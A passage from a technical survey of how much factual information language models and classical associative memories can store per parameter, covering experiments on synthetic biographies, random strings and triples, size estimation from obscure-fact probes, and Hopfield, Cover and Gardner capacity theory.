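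The effect can be even more extreme when the filler is real web text. For *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), Gu, Lyu and colleagues trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on synthetic biographies mixed into a large web corpus. A 70-million-parameter model learned almost nothing about 320,000 people when their biographies made up 25% of the text or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. At a share of 20%, accuracy was still close to zero even after Gu and colleagues extended training until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

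The model was probably large enough. If the lists of options were about as long as Allen-Zhu and Li's, the attributes of 320,000 people come to around 15 million bits, and 70 million parameters should have room for about 140 million. Gu and colleagues explain the result as competition for space. Training reduces the total loss, so capacity goes to whatever lowers the loss most per bit stored, and web text offers an almost endless supply of useful patterns. A fact about one invented person lowers the loss only when that person comes up. Below a certain frequency, storing that fact lowers the loss less than using the same space for patterns from web text, no matter how long training lasts.

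This explanation implies that discarding some of the biographies at random should help, because the remaining ones then appear more often. When this was tried, the model memorised more people in total, even though it was trained on fewer.

Applying the 2-bit figure to commercial models is therefore risky. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they believe is more than the content of English Wikipedia and all English textbooks. They estimate that these texts contain 20.5 billion words, so the claim holds only if each word carries less than 0.7 bits of knowledge on average, which they do not measure. Even if the claim is right, a model trained on web text would also use much of its capacity for other things.

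### Rounding the weights and adding experts

After training, Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the models' 16-bit weights to 8 bits with GPTQ, a standard method. This had almost no effect on capacity, even for models at the peak of 2 bits per parameter, so those models stored about a quarter of what 8-bit weights can physically hold.

Rounding to 4 bits reduced the ratio to about 0.7, even though a 4-bit weight should have room for 2 bits of fact. The rounding took place after training, so the model could not rearrange its facts to suit the coarser weights. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest including the rounding in training. Without that, 4-bit weights hold only 0.18 bits of fact per bit of memory, compared with 0.25 for 8-bit weights. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that ordinary small models still write rare words after aggressive rounding but can no longer define them.

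They also tested mixtures of experts, which many large models use to save computation. Several smaller feedforward layers, called experts, replace the usual one, and a router sends each token to one or a few of them. In the tested models, each token used one of 32 experts, so the models ran 8.8% of their parameters for each token. Yet capacity per parameter, counting all the experts, was only 1.3 times lower than in ordinary models at 1,000 exposures and 1.5 times lower at 100.

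The loss for rare facts may be greater than this. In a 2025 follow-up that used the same biographies at 100 exposures, Allen-Zhu reports that a model with 32 experts may learn only a tenth as much as an ordinary one. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier factor of 1.5, so the results for models with experts are much less certain at 100 exposures than at 1,000.

### Removing the feedforward layers

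At 1,000 exposures, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored about 2 bits per parameter even without feedforward layers. Shrinking each feedforward layer to a quarter of its size also made no difference.

The ratio is per parameter, and removing the feedforward layers also removes most of the parameters, so this result does not show that those layers store nothing. The small GPT-2 has about 57 million weights in its feedforward layers, 28 million in attention and 2.5 million in the embedding rows it uses. Without the feedforward layers, about 31 million weights remain. At 2 bits each, they can hold 62 million bits instead of 175 million. The model loses most of its capacity, but no more than its smaller size would predict.

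The test shows that attention weights can store facts about as efficiently as feedforward weights. This is consistent with a proof by Nichani and colleagues that a one-layer transformer with only attention can store a number of facts roughly proportional to its number of attention parameters. They also prove that a model with both kinds of layer can trade parameters in one for parameters in the other.

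At 100 exposures, removing the feedforward layers cut the ratio by a factor of more than 1.5, although layers a quarter of the size did as well as full-sized ones. Since the difference disappears with longer training, the feedforward layers seem to help the model learn facts faster rather than store more per weight.

Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, found something similar in ordinary language modelling. Deleting the feedforward layers from a 20-layer model, with everything else unchanged, raised its loss by 0.47 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). But the gap between this smaller model and a standard four-layer model of equal size was only 0.006 nats after training on 105 billion tokens. Separate pairs trained on 30 billion and 5 billion tokens had larger gaps, of 0.019 and 0.046 nats.

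The remaining gap was largest where the text contained few clues and the model had to rely on its weights. Most of the training text was synthetic and full of worked reasoning, so Ndubuaku and colleagues predicted a larger gap, of 0.02 to 0.05 nats, on educational web pages, which require more knowledge to predict. The measured gap was 0.040. Feedforward layers therefore seem to have some advantage for recalling facts, at least in models of this size (about 24 million parameters) and with this much training.

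The type of feedforward layer also affects learning speed. LLaMA and Mistral, two newer designs with gated layers, matched GPT-2 at 1,000 exposures but stored 1.3 times less per parameter at 100 exposures. Allen-Zhu and Li changed LLaMA step by step until it resembled GPT-2, and in the larger models, replacing the gated layers with plain ones closed the gap. They also found gated layers less stable to train. In the follow-up, Allen-Zhu kept the gates and recovered about half of the lost capacity by adding small layers that mix information between neighbouring tokens. These layers add less than 0.5% to the parameter count, so they must work mainly by making learning easier.

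Allen-Zhu and Li informally tested where models close to their capacity store facts by removing the last layer and checking what was left. If every layer stored an equal and separate share, a 12-layer model would lose one twelfth of its facts, but the models lost much more. Allen-Zhu and Li take this as a sign that storage is spread across layers in a complicated way. However, removing a layer also disrupts how the model reads out facts from earlier layers, so the missing facts may still have been stored in those layers.

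The mixture-of-experts models give better evidence about feedforward weights, though Allen-Zhu and Li do not use them this way. Each block has 64d² expert weights and only 4d² attention weights, so a ratio of about 1.5 bits per parameter means that the block stores roughly 100d² bits. Even if every attention weight used all 16 bits of its number format, attention could hold only 64d² of those bits, and the experts would have to hold the rest. If attention weights hold at most 2.3 bits each, the highest ratio in any of the GPT-2 models, the experts must hold about 1.5 bits per weight.

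The same reasoning gives a rough range for ordinary feedforward layers. A plain block has 4d² attention weights and 8d² feedforward weights, so an average of 2 bits per weight gives 24d² bits. The feedforward weights would have to hold 3 bits each if attention stored nothing, or about 1.85 if attention weights held 2.3 bits each. The 2-bit figure describes the whole transformer after long training, so it determines the feedforward layers' share only to within this range.

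## Measuring capacity with random strings and random triples

The biography measurements do not count the sentence patterns a model stores. Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by training models on text with no patterns, which gave their higher figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Basareh and colleagues trained models on facts without sentences and found that capacity seemed to grow far faster than the number of weights, but only because the count left out the embedding table.

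### Memorisation as compression

Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, can use a language model's predictions to compress a text into a file whose length in bits is almost exactly the model's total loss on that text. Morris and colleagues define memorisation in terms of this length. If training on a text makes its compressed file shorter, the weights must contain information about that text.

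With ordinary text, however, a model can shorten the code without memorising anything. For example, a model that can multiply will predict the 31 digits of 2¹⁰⁰ even if it has never seen them. Morris and colleagues therefore compare the trained model with a reference model that knows the general patterns of the data, and count only how much further the trained model shortens the code.

Random text makes this comparison exact because general knowledge can't help a model predict it. In the main experiment, every string has 64 tokens, each picked uniformly and independently from 2,048 options. Each token contains log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a string contains 704. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half needs only 64 bits to encode the string, so it has memorised the other 640. The total memorised is the sum of these savings over all the strings.

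Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on different-sized sets of random strings and took the largest number of bits each model stored as its capacity. The number of bits stored grows with the data until the model is full, then levels off. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at 25.1 million bits, the content of about 35,700 strings. If trained on twice as many strings, it would store about half of each on average.

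The plateau held over a wide range of set sizes. In one model, the totals for most sets agreed to within 3%, but the total was about a fifth lower for the set of 4 million strings and almost a half lower for the largest set, of 8 million. Every run lasted one million steps of 2,048 strings, so the model saw each string 128,000 times in a set of 16,000 but only 256 times in the set of 8 million. Morris and colleagues expect that longer training would have closed the gap.

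### The spread around 3.6

Capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers (bfloat16) and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers across models of 16 different shapes. The better-known figure of 3.6 comes from fitting a line to capacity against model size, which gave a slope of 3.64 in bfloat16.

Individual models stored between 2.86 and 3.94 bits per parameter in bfloat16, and between 3.02 and 4.23 in 32-bit numbers. In bfloat16, capacity was especially low for the model with eight layers and a width of 32 (2.86) and the model with one layer and a width of 256 (2.88). Among single-layer models, capacity per parameter fell steadily as width increased, but deeper models showed no such trend. A figure of 3.6 is therefore typical for these models, but it varies with their shape.

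The embedding table makes up 65,536 of the smallest model's about 80,000 weights, or 82%, but less than 8% of the weights in the model with 6.86 million parameters. Yet the two models store similar amounts per weight, 3.93 and 3.65 bits. Even if every embedding weight in the larger model used all 16 bits of its format, the table could hold only 8.4 million of the 25.1 million bits that model stores. The attention and feedforward layers must hold the rest, an average of at least 2.6 bits per weight.

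Adapters give some idea of how the feedforward layers contribute. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a larger pretrained model, Tan and colleagues found that adapters on feedforward matrices stored 2.27 bits per trainable weight, more than four times the 0.53 bits for adapters on attention matrices. They suggest that a change to a feedforward layer affects the vector at its own position directly, while a change to attention acts through averages over earlier positions. But these adapters were trained on frozen networks, and the Qwen runs were short, so the gap may reflect ease of training more than the capacity of each kind of layer.

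Doubling the precision adds only 9% because the 16 extra bits of the 32-bit format make only fine adjustments to each weight. Neighbouring numbers in bfloat16 already differ by less than 1%. A network's predictions usually change smoothly with its weights, so two networks that differ only in these last digits will make almost the same predictions and cannot have memorised very different strings. A network could in principle be built to amplify the last digits, as the √N constructions do, but ordinary training does not seem to produce such networks.

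Morris and colleagues also varied the vocabulary from 128 to 4,096 tokens and the length of the strings from 4 to 256. The 3.64-bit rule predicted how much the models would memorise with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%. However, strings of 32 tokens or fewer did not contain enough data to fill the model, so the test shows little about capacity for strings that short.

All these figures are lower bounds, since training may miss better weights. Tan and colleagues repeated the measurement by retraining all the weights of a model with 2.2 million parameters. The model stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. By then, doubling the training steps added no more than 4%, so this method seems unlikely to give much higher values.

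### The smallest model that recalls everything

Morris and colleagues fixed the model and looked for the most it could store. Basareh and colleagues instead fixed a set of random triples and looked for the smallest model that could store it. Each subject, relation and object in these triples is a single token. A set with n entities and three relations has 3n facts, and the 11 sets ranged from 45 to 49,920 facts.

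For each set, they tried 60 combinations of training settings with each of two learning-rate schedules, repeating every trial from three random starts. Within a trial, they halved or doubled the model's width, then narrowed the range to find the smallest width that worked. A run succeeded only if the model got every fact right and kept doing so for 50 steps. Each step used the whole set, because random batches had caused sudden jumps in the loss and made the models appear to need more width.

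The required width grew very slowly, from about 3 for 45 facts to 19 for 49,920. The best fit, with N for the number of facts and ln for the natural logarithm, was

d = 2.756 · ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

A statistical test rejected both a straight line and a power law, in which width would grow as a fixed power of N. The power law and the logarithm both fit the data for up to 6,240 facts, so only the larger sets distinguish them. Basareh and colleagues found a similar curve when they fixed the width and searched for the largest set.

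A one-layer model has about 12d² weights outside its embedding table. If d grows like log N, these weights grow only like (log N)², while the information in the facts grows slightly faster than N. By this count, a model could hold far more facts with a modest increase in size, and earlier findings that capacity grows in proportion to parameters would be wrong. Basareh and colleagues draw the first conclusion and suggest that language models may have room for much more knowledge than earlier estimates indicate.

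### Counting the embedding table

Every entity has its own token, and every token has its own row of d weights in the embedding table, so a larger set of facts automatically gives the model a larger table. Counting these weights changes the picture:

| Facts | Smallest width (average of three runs) | Share of weights in the table | Bits per weight outside the table | Bits per weight overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
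| 45 | 3.3 | 25% | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 780 | 9.0 | 68% | 5.7 | 1.80 |
| 1,560 | 10.3 | 79% | 9.8 | 2.06 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | 92% | 25.7 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 99% | 151.6 | 2.18 |

Basareh and colleagues report that the overall figure stays between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter at the six largest sizes. They find that curves that level off fit these figures well, while curves that keep rising do not.

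In fact, a constant number of bits per parameter predicts the logarithm. With n entities and three relations, the facts contain 3n·log₂ n bits. The table has about n·d weights, and for large sets nearly all the weights are in the table. If each weight stores c bits, then 3n·log₂ n = c·n·d, and n cancels, which leaves

d = (3/c) · log₂ n

For the largest set, n is 16,640 and log₂ n is 14.0. With c = 2.2, the formula gives a width of 19.1, and the measured width was 19. For 4,160 entities, the formula gives 16.4, and the measured width was 16. The slow growth in width is therefore ordinary linear scaling, in which the weights come from the table.

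Ordinary language models have no such growing table. To test a smaller table, Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 but went from 9,216 entities with one relation to 96 entities with 96 relations, which made the vocabulary 48 times smaller. The required width rose from 6 to 45, so the layers grew. Counting all weights, the first model stores 121,000 bits in about 55,800 weights, or 2.2 bits per weight, and the last stores 61,000 bits in about 33,600 weights, or 1.8 bits per weight. The table's share of the weights falls from 99% to 26%, yet the number of bits per weight drops by less than a fifth.

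Basareh and colleagues found a similar result when they varied depth. At a fixed width of 8, going from one layer to 16 raised the largest set a model could memorise from 730 facts to 4,850, which they describe as slower than linear growth. Capacity stayed between 1.9 and 2.4 bits per parameter, counting all the weights, at every depth they tested, even though more than half the weights of the 16-layer model are outside the table.

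Basareh and colleagues repeated the search with OLMo-3, a newer design with gated feedforward layers, and found that a width of 6 was enough for 6,240 facts, compared with 14.3 for GPT-2. That is about 5.3 bits per parameter if the model uses one embedding table for both input and output, as in the GPT-2 runs, or 2.7 if it uses two. Both figures are higher than 2.19 bits per parameter, so 2.19 is not a ceiling for every design.

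### Why the estimates differ

The measurements differ in several ways at once:

| Measurement | Data | Standard of recall | Exposures | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies | Partial credit | 1,000 | 2 to 2.3 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | Partial credit | 256 to 128,000 | 3.51 (16-bit), 3.83 (32-bit) |
| Tan and colleagues, short run | Random strings | Partial credit | Under 400 | 3.04 |
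| Tan and colleagues, long run | Random strings | Partial credit | Under 6,000 | 3.95 |
| Basareh and colleagues, six largest sets | Random triples | Every fact correct | Up to 40,000 | 2.04 to 2.19 |

**Names and wording** do not seem to explain the low figure from the biographies. A model has to use some weights to store sentences and recognise names of several tokens, but the triples, which have no sentences and only single-token names, also give about 2. Allen-Zhu and Li had already found only small effects when they varied the wording.

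Training length matters for both the biographies and the random strings, but it can't be the main reason for the gap. In Tan and colleagues' short run, the model trained on each random string fewer than 400 times and stored 3.04 bits per parameter. That is more than the biography models stored after 1,000 exposures, or the triple models after as many as 40,000. The model had already trained on ordinary text, but Tan and colleagues found that such pretraining did not increase their adapters' capacity for random strings.

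Exact recall is a stricter standard than partial compression, so requiring it lowers measured capacity. Tan and colleagues' adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B stored 93% of the information in 1,600 strings, or about 1.9 bits per trainable weight. With 3,200 strings it stored only 54% of the information, but this amounted to more per weight, 2.2 bits. Requiring nearly complete recall therefore lowered the figure by about 14%. Requiring perfect recall might lower it somewhat more, but an effect of this size would explain only a small part of the difference between 2.2 and 3.5.

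A growing vocabulary doesn't explain it either. Shrinking the vocabulary in the triple experiments lowered the ratio instead of raising it, and Morris and colleagues' rule worked across a 32-fold range of vocabulary sizes.

How a model is trained can have a larger effect than any of these. When Basareh and colleagues searched over only the learning rate and batch size, the required width grew roughly as N^0.75, so the weights outside the table grew faster than the number of facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for two-layer transformers trained to learn one random label for each short input. This task closely resembles the set with 96 entities and 96 relations, for which Basareh and colleagues' best model stored 1.8 bits per parameter. The way memorisation was measured can't explain the lower figure, because partial credit should only raise it.

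In the same two-layer transformers, the number of passes through the data needed to learn the labels grew exponentially with the fraction of capacity in use. According to the fitted curve, filling a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 passes, and filling half takes about 3,100. Measuring capacity with a fixed amount of training can therefore give a figure well below the limit.

A measured capacity can also be low for reasons unrelated to storage. Tan and colleagues added an adapter to a frozen network with random weights, and it stored only 0.71 bits per trainable weight. The network's output scores were so small that no token could get a probability above about 2%. When they added one trainable number to scale the scores, the same adapter stored 3.23 bits per weight.

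The main difference these experiments leave untested is the form of the data. In a long random string, each token follows a context that soon becomes unique, and one pass through the string trains the model to predict dozens of tokens. In a set of triples, many facts share a subject or a relation, so the model has to distinguish overlapping keys. This could make triples harder to store, which would fit the fall from 2.2 to 1.8 bits as more facts shared each subject. A direct test would train the same model on both kinds of data, with equally careful tuning.

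### From invented data to real facts

In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure capacity for real facts. They trained models of up to 500 million parameters on facts such as founding dates and legal representatives from a table of 10 million Chinese companies. They measured capacity as the largest number of facts a model could be trained on and still reproduce at least 95% of them exactly.

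Capacity grew in proportion to the number of weights outside the embedding table. A line fitted to models with up to 38 million such weights correctly predicted the capacity of one with 308 million. Capacity also grew with training, levelling off at about 1,000 passes through the data. Models trained for fewer than 35 passes reproduced almost no facts exactly.

Lu and colleagues found the same straight line for facts from Wikidata, a public database. They extended it to all of Wikidata's roughly 15 billion facts and concluded that a model would need about 1 trillion weights outside its embedding table to memorise them in 100 passes, or 67 weights per fact. An answer chosen from 15 billion equally likely options contains only 34 bits, so the models stored at most about half a bit per weight, unless typical answers contain more than 34 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the same facts would fit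 into about 250 billion parameters. The 1 trillion figure therefore reflects the short training as well as the amount of information, and it depends on the line holding for models thousands of times larger than any that Lu and colleagues trained.

Real facts are also partly predictable, which makes their information content hard to measure. Some of the models could guess an unseen company's longitude because its name included a region, and how much capital it had because fruit shops are usually smaller than investment companies. Counting facts gives these predictable facts the same weight as facts that a model can only memorise.

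Related facts might save space too, but the evidence conflicts. Lu and colleagues found that learning a fact in both directions, from company to representative and back, took as much capacity as learning two unrelated facts. In Basareh and colleagues' experiments, sets with symmetric relations needed less width than fully random ones with the full search over training settings, but not with the restricted search. The inefficiency that Lu and colleagues observed may therefore come partly from training, although the two tasks differ.

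### Estimating size from obscure facts

If a model can store only so many bits per parameter, the amount it knows should give some indication of its size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) used this idea to estimate the undisclosed sizes of commercial models. The test has 1,400 questions about facts that a model can hardly work out by reasoning, such as the founding years of museums and the work of little-known computer scientists.

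Li sorted the questions into seven levels of obscurity using six models, ranging from one with 500 million parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to a level if that level's model answers it correctly and the next smaller one does not. Li dropped questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. This selection favours questions on which larger models do better, so it creates part of the link between score and model size.

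Li then tested 93 open models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. After Li removed 89 ambiguous or faulty questions, the average score rose by 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, and size explained 91% of the variation in scores. To check the method, Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.48, and 72% were within a factor of two of the true size. The 90% range extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction, so for GPT-5.5, estimated at about 4.7 trillion parameters, it runs from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

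Such estimates are sensitive to small changes in score, because a five-point difference changes the estimated size by a factor of two. A model that declines to answer when unsure will therefore look smaller than it is. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 was about a quarter of that for Opus 4.5, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals.

The estimates also depend on how answers are scored. Li's first version deducted points for wrong answers and estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. An independent reanalysis, *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), found that the code had set negative scores for a level to zero, which raised small models' scores, and that 131 questions were ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to 1.5 trillion. In reply, Li tried several scoring rules and sets of calibration models and got estimates from 1.9 to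 10.4 trillion. The revised version no longer deducts points for wrong answers.

The tests cannot show whether models store 2 or 3.6 bits per parameter. At around 10 bits each, the answers to all 1,400 questions contain only about 14,000 bits, a tiny sample of what a large model stores. The tests do suggest that storage has not become much more efficient. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores at the same model size rose by only 0.13 percentage points per month, which could be due to chance. The conclusion was the same in every variation of the reanalysis. Scores on a difficult science test, by comparison, rose by about 2 points per month.

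For mixtures of experts, the total number of parameters predicted scores better than the number used for each token, explaining 67% of the variation compared with 41%. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that unused experts still hold facts. However, according to the reanalysis, the numbers of parameters in use fell within a narrow range, which makes a close correlation harder to obtain. In Li's first version, the advantage was modest when measured by the error in estimated size, which was a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for parameters in use.

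Recall depends only partly on model size. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references. In 16 ordinary models from four families, model size and the frequency of the topic in training data together explained 60% of the variation in recall, and 74 to 94% within single families. Li's questions show that the frequency of the particular fact also matters. For well-known places and institutions, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding or opening year only 47% of the time, probably because most texts that mention a famous bridge don't say when it opened.

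## Limits for memories with dense patterns

Measurements give only lower bounds on capacity, so upper limits must come from theory. The simplest theory covers dense patterns, in which about half the units are active (coding level f = 0.5). Sparse patterns, in which few units are active, have different limits.

### The Hopfield network

*Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) describes a memory that retrieves a whole item from part of it. In Hopfield's example, the fragment "& Wannier, (1941)" should be enough to retrieve the full reference to a physics paper. In the standard version of his network, each of the N units is either on (+1) or off (−1).

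Hopfield stored patterns with the Hebbian rule, using each pattern as both key and value. The weight between two units is then the number of patterns in which they agree minus the number in which they differ. Recall starts from a damaged copy of a pattern, and the units update one at a time in random order. Each unit computes the sum of the other units' values multiplied by the connecting weights, then becomes +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. Hopfield showed that, because the weight from unit i to unit j equals the weight from j to i, every change in a unit's value lowers the energy, defined as minus the sum of Wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ over all pairs of units. The energy cannot fall forever, so the network must settle.

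Hopfield simulated a network of 30 units with 5 stored patterns. When up to 5 units started with the wrong value, the network settled in the nearest stored pattern more than 90% of the time. With 12 wrong units, it did so only 20% of the time. About 10% of runs from random starting points ended in stable states that resembled none of the patterns.

### Signal and cross-talk

A network in a stored pattern stays there only if every unit's total input has the right sign. The stored pattern contributes N − 1 in the right direction. Each other pattern contributes N − 1 terms of +1 or −1 with random signs, so with p patterns the cross-talk is a sum of about pN random signs and has a typical size of √(pN). The ratio of signal to cross-talk is therefore about √(N/p).

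The cross-talk is close to normally distributed, so this ratio determines the fraction of units that flip. With 1,000 units and 100 patterns, the ratio is 3.2 and about 0.08% of the units flip. With 200 patterns, it is 2.2 and 1.3% flip. This fraction depends only on p/N, so the number of patterns that can be stored at a fixed error rate grows in proportion to N.

This calculation covers only the first step. Each flipped unit also disturbs the totals of the others, which may flip in turn. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing infinite numbers of patterns in a spin-glass model of neural networks*, followed this process to its end in very large networks and found a limit of about 0.14N patterns. At that load, about 0.4% of the units flip in the first step. According to their longer account, *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Networks Near Saturation*, fewer than 1.5% are wrong once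 the network has settled. Just above the limit, the stable states near the stored patterns disappear all at once. Schönsberg, Roudi and Treves (2022), in *Efficiency of Local Learning Rules in Threshold-Linear Associative Networks*, put the error at that point at 50%, no better than chance.

Hopfield had estimated a similar figure, about 0.15N, from simulations with 30 and 100 units. But his units took the values 0 and 1, and he noted that using +1 and −1 would double the capacity at the same accuracy, so his figure is not strictly comparable with 0.14N. The 0.14N figure comes from the replica method, a technique from physics that is not a full mathematical proof. *Capacity of the Hebbian-Hopfield network associative memory* (2024) cites a rigorous proof that the limit is at least 0.113N.

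Exact recall is much harder because all N units must be right at once. With p stored patterns, the chance that a particular unit is wrong falls roughly as e^(−N/2p), so the expected number of wrong units stays small only if p is below about N/(2 ln N). *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory* (1987) rigorously derives this limit for recalling most of the patterns exactly, and half that limit, N/(4 ln N), for recalling all of them. With 1,000 units, the limits are 72 and 36 patterns, compared with 140 if a few errors are acceptable.

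### From patterns to bits

Together, 0.14N dense patterns of N bits each contain 0.14N² bits. The network has about N² directed weights, counting the weight from i to j separately from the weight from j to i, which gives 0.14 bits per directed weight. The two weights in each pair are always equal, so only half of the weights are independent, which gives 0.28 bits per independent weight.

These figures don't account for recall errors. If 1.5% of the units are wrong, each unit conveys about 0.89 bits instead of 1, which lowers the figures to about 0.12 and 0.25 bits. If recall must be exact, each directed weight in a network of N units stores 1/(2 ln N) bits, which is about 0.07 bits for 1,000 units and approaches zero as the network grows.

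The Hebbian rule stores fewer patterns than it could because it does not correct for overlaps between them. According to *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024), a rule that makes this correction using the correlation matrix of the patterns raises the capacity to N patterns, or 1 bit per directed weight. The matrix C⁻¹ in ROME makes a similar correction.

This question becomes simpler if the weights don't have to be symmetric. Mézard (1989), in *The space of interactions in neural networks*, points out that the conditions for storing a set of patterns then separate into one problem for each unit. Each unit must use its own incoming weights to produce its correct value for all p patterns, given the values of the other units. This is the task of a perceptron, or threshold unit, which outputs yes if the score w·x is positive and no if it is negative.

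### Counting the labelings

There are 2^p ways to label p inputs with yes or no. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, asked how many of these a threshold unit can produce with a suitable choice of weights. (Later work usually cites his 1965 paper on the subject.)

A unit with two weights, w₁ and w₂, gives the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) the scores w₁, w₂ and w₁ + w₂. If the first two scores have the same sign, the third must have that sign too. This rules out two of the eight ways to label the three inputs positive or negative, and the unit can produce the other six.

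A fourth input, (1, −1), has the score w₁ − w₂. In four of the six labelings, w₁ and w₂ have opposite signs, which determine the sign of this score, so the new input can have only one label. In the other two, w₁ and w₂ have the same sign, and the new input can have either label. The total is 4 + 2 × 2 = 8 labelings, half of the 16.

The same reasoning works for any number of weights. A new input can take either label if some weights that produce the old labels also give it a score of exactly zero, since a tiny change can then push the score either way. Fixing one score at zero uses up one degree of freedom, so the number of such labelings is the count for a unit with one weight fewer. Writing C(p, N) for the number of labelings of p inputs that N weights can produce, we get

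C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1)

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, repeats this step until it gives an explicit formula:

C(p, N) = 2 · [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)]

For four inputs and two weights, this is 2 × (1 + 3) = 8, as before. The formula holds whenever no N of the inputs are linearly dependent, even if the inputs are not random.

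Dividing by 2^p gives the probability that the unit can produce a randomly chosen labeling. This equals the probability of getting fewer than N heads in p − 1 tosses of a fair coin. When p is 2N, there are 2N − 1 tosses, and fewer than N heads is exactly as likely as N or more. The probability is therefore one half for every N. Around this point it changes more and more sharply as N grows:

| Number of weights | 1.5 inputs per weight | 1.8 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
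|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 69% | 50% | 33% | 15% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 93% | 50% | 9% | 0.08% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 50% | 0.001% | under 0.001% |

This is because the number of heads rarely differs from its average by more than a few times √p, which is a small fraction of p when p is large. Several mathematicians had derived the count before Cover, but he used it to define a capacity of two patterns per adjustable weight. This confirmed a conjecture that his colleague Koford had based on experiments.

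A threshold unit can store two random labels per weight, or 2 bits, since each label carries one bit. A network of N such units can store 2N patterns, or 2N² bits, in its N² directed weights. Schönsberg and colleagues note that this is about 14 times the capacity of the Hebbian rule.

### Gardner's volume

Elizabeth Gardner reached the same limit in 1987 by calculating what fraction of all possible weights would give the right answers for fixed inputs and labels. Cover had instead fixed only the inputs and counted labelings.

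The length of the weight vector doesn't affect the sign of a score, so we can consider only weight vectors of one fixed length, which form a sphere. For the unit with two weights, the sphere is a circle. Each of the four inputs above divides the circle into a half where the unit outputs yes and a half where it outputs no. Together, the four dividing lines cut the circle into eight equal arcs, one for each labeling the unit can produce. The weights that store any one labeling therefore make up an eighth of the circle.

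In N dimensions, each new pattern cuts away more of the sphere. Gardner used the replica method to calculate the typical fraction that remains for random patterns when N is large. As the number of patterns approaches 2N, the remaining region shrinks towards a single point, so any two sets of weights that still work are almost identical. Beyond 2N patterns, there are typically no weights that work. Shcherbina and Tirozzi later proved this limit, as Ding and Sun report in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (2018).

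Gardner's method also shows the cost of a safety margin. Suppose each score must have the right sign and also exceed κ in size, where 1 is the typical size of the score for a random input. *Negative spherical perceptron* (2013) gives her formula for the largest number of patterns per weight:

α(κ) = 1 / [ (1/√(2π)) ∫ (z + κ)² e^(−z²/2) dz ], with z running from −κ to infinity

With no margin, the expression in square brackets is one half and the limit is 2 patterns per weight. A margin of 0.5 lowers the limit to 0.96, and a margin of 1 lowers it to 0.52. A memory needs some margin to correct damaged keys. At 2 patterns per weight, scores can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the network may not correct even a small error.

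Training can get close to the limit. If two sets of weights both give the right answers, their average does too, so all the weights that work form a single connected region. Mézard notes that several known algorithms reach optimal capacity in this case.

### Weights with only two values

If each weight can only be +1 or −1, N weights hold N bits, so they can store at most N random labels, or 1 pattern per weight. Krauth and Mézard (1989), in *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings*, calculated that the actual limit is about 0.83 patterns per weight.

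A rough argument gives nearly the same number. The 2^N possible settings of the weights are points scattered over Gardner's sphere. Once the region of good weights covers less than a fraction 1/2^N of the sphere, it will probably miss all of them. Krauth and Mézard found from Gardner's results that the region shrinks to this size at 0.85 patterns per weight. The argument isn't exact because it treats the region as if it had a completely random shape.

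An earlier calculation by Gardner and Derrida had given 4/π, or about 1.27, which is impossible because it exceeds 1. Krauth and Mézard corrected it by accounting for how good weight settings fall into separate groups when the weights can't vary smoothly. But their calculation still used the replica method, so it was not a full proof. Ding and Sun proved in 2018 that the limit is at least the predicted value, and Huang proved in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (2024) that it is no higher. Both proofs relied on numerical conditions that nobody had rigorously verified. *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (Shmalo, 2026) presents a computer-assisted proof that these conditions hold, which would complete the argument and place the limit between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600.

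Simple storage rules fall far short of this limit. When Hopfield kept only the sign of each Hebbian weight, his network of 100 units stored the most information with about 13 patterns. This was roughly N²/8 bits in N²/2 independent weights, or a quarter of a bit per weight. *Storage capacity of networks with discrete synapses and sparsely encoded memories* (Feng and Brunel, 2021) gives this rule's capacity in large networks as about 0.1N patterns, compared with 0.14N for the full Hebbian weights. Reducing the weights to two values therefore lowers the Hebbian rule's capacity by less than a third, while it lowers the best possible capacity by more than half, from 2N to 0.83N.

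### What the number 2 assumes

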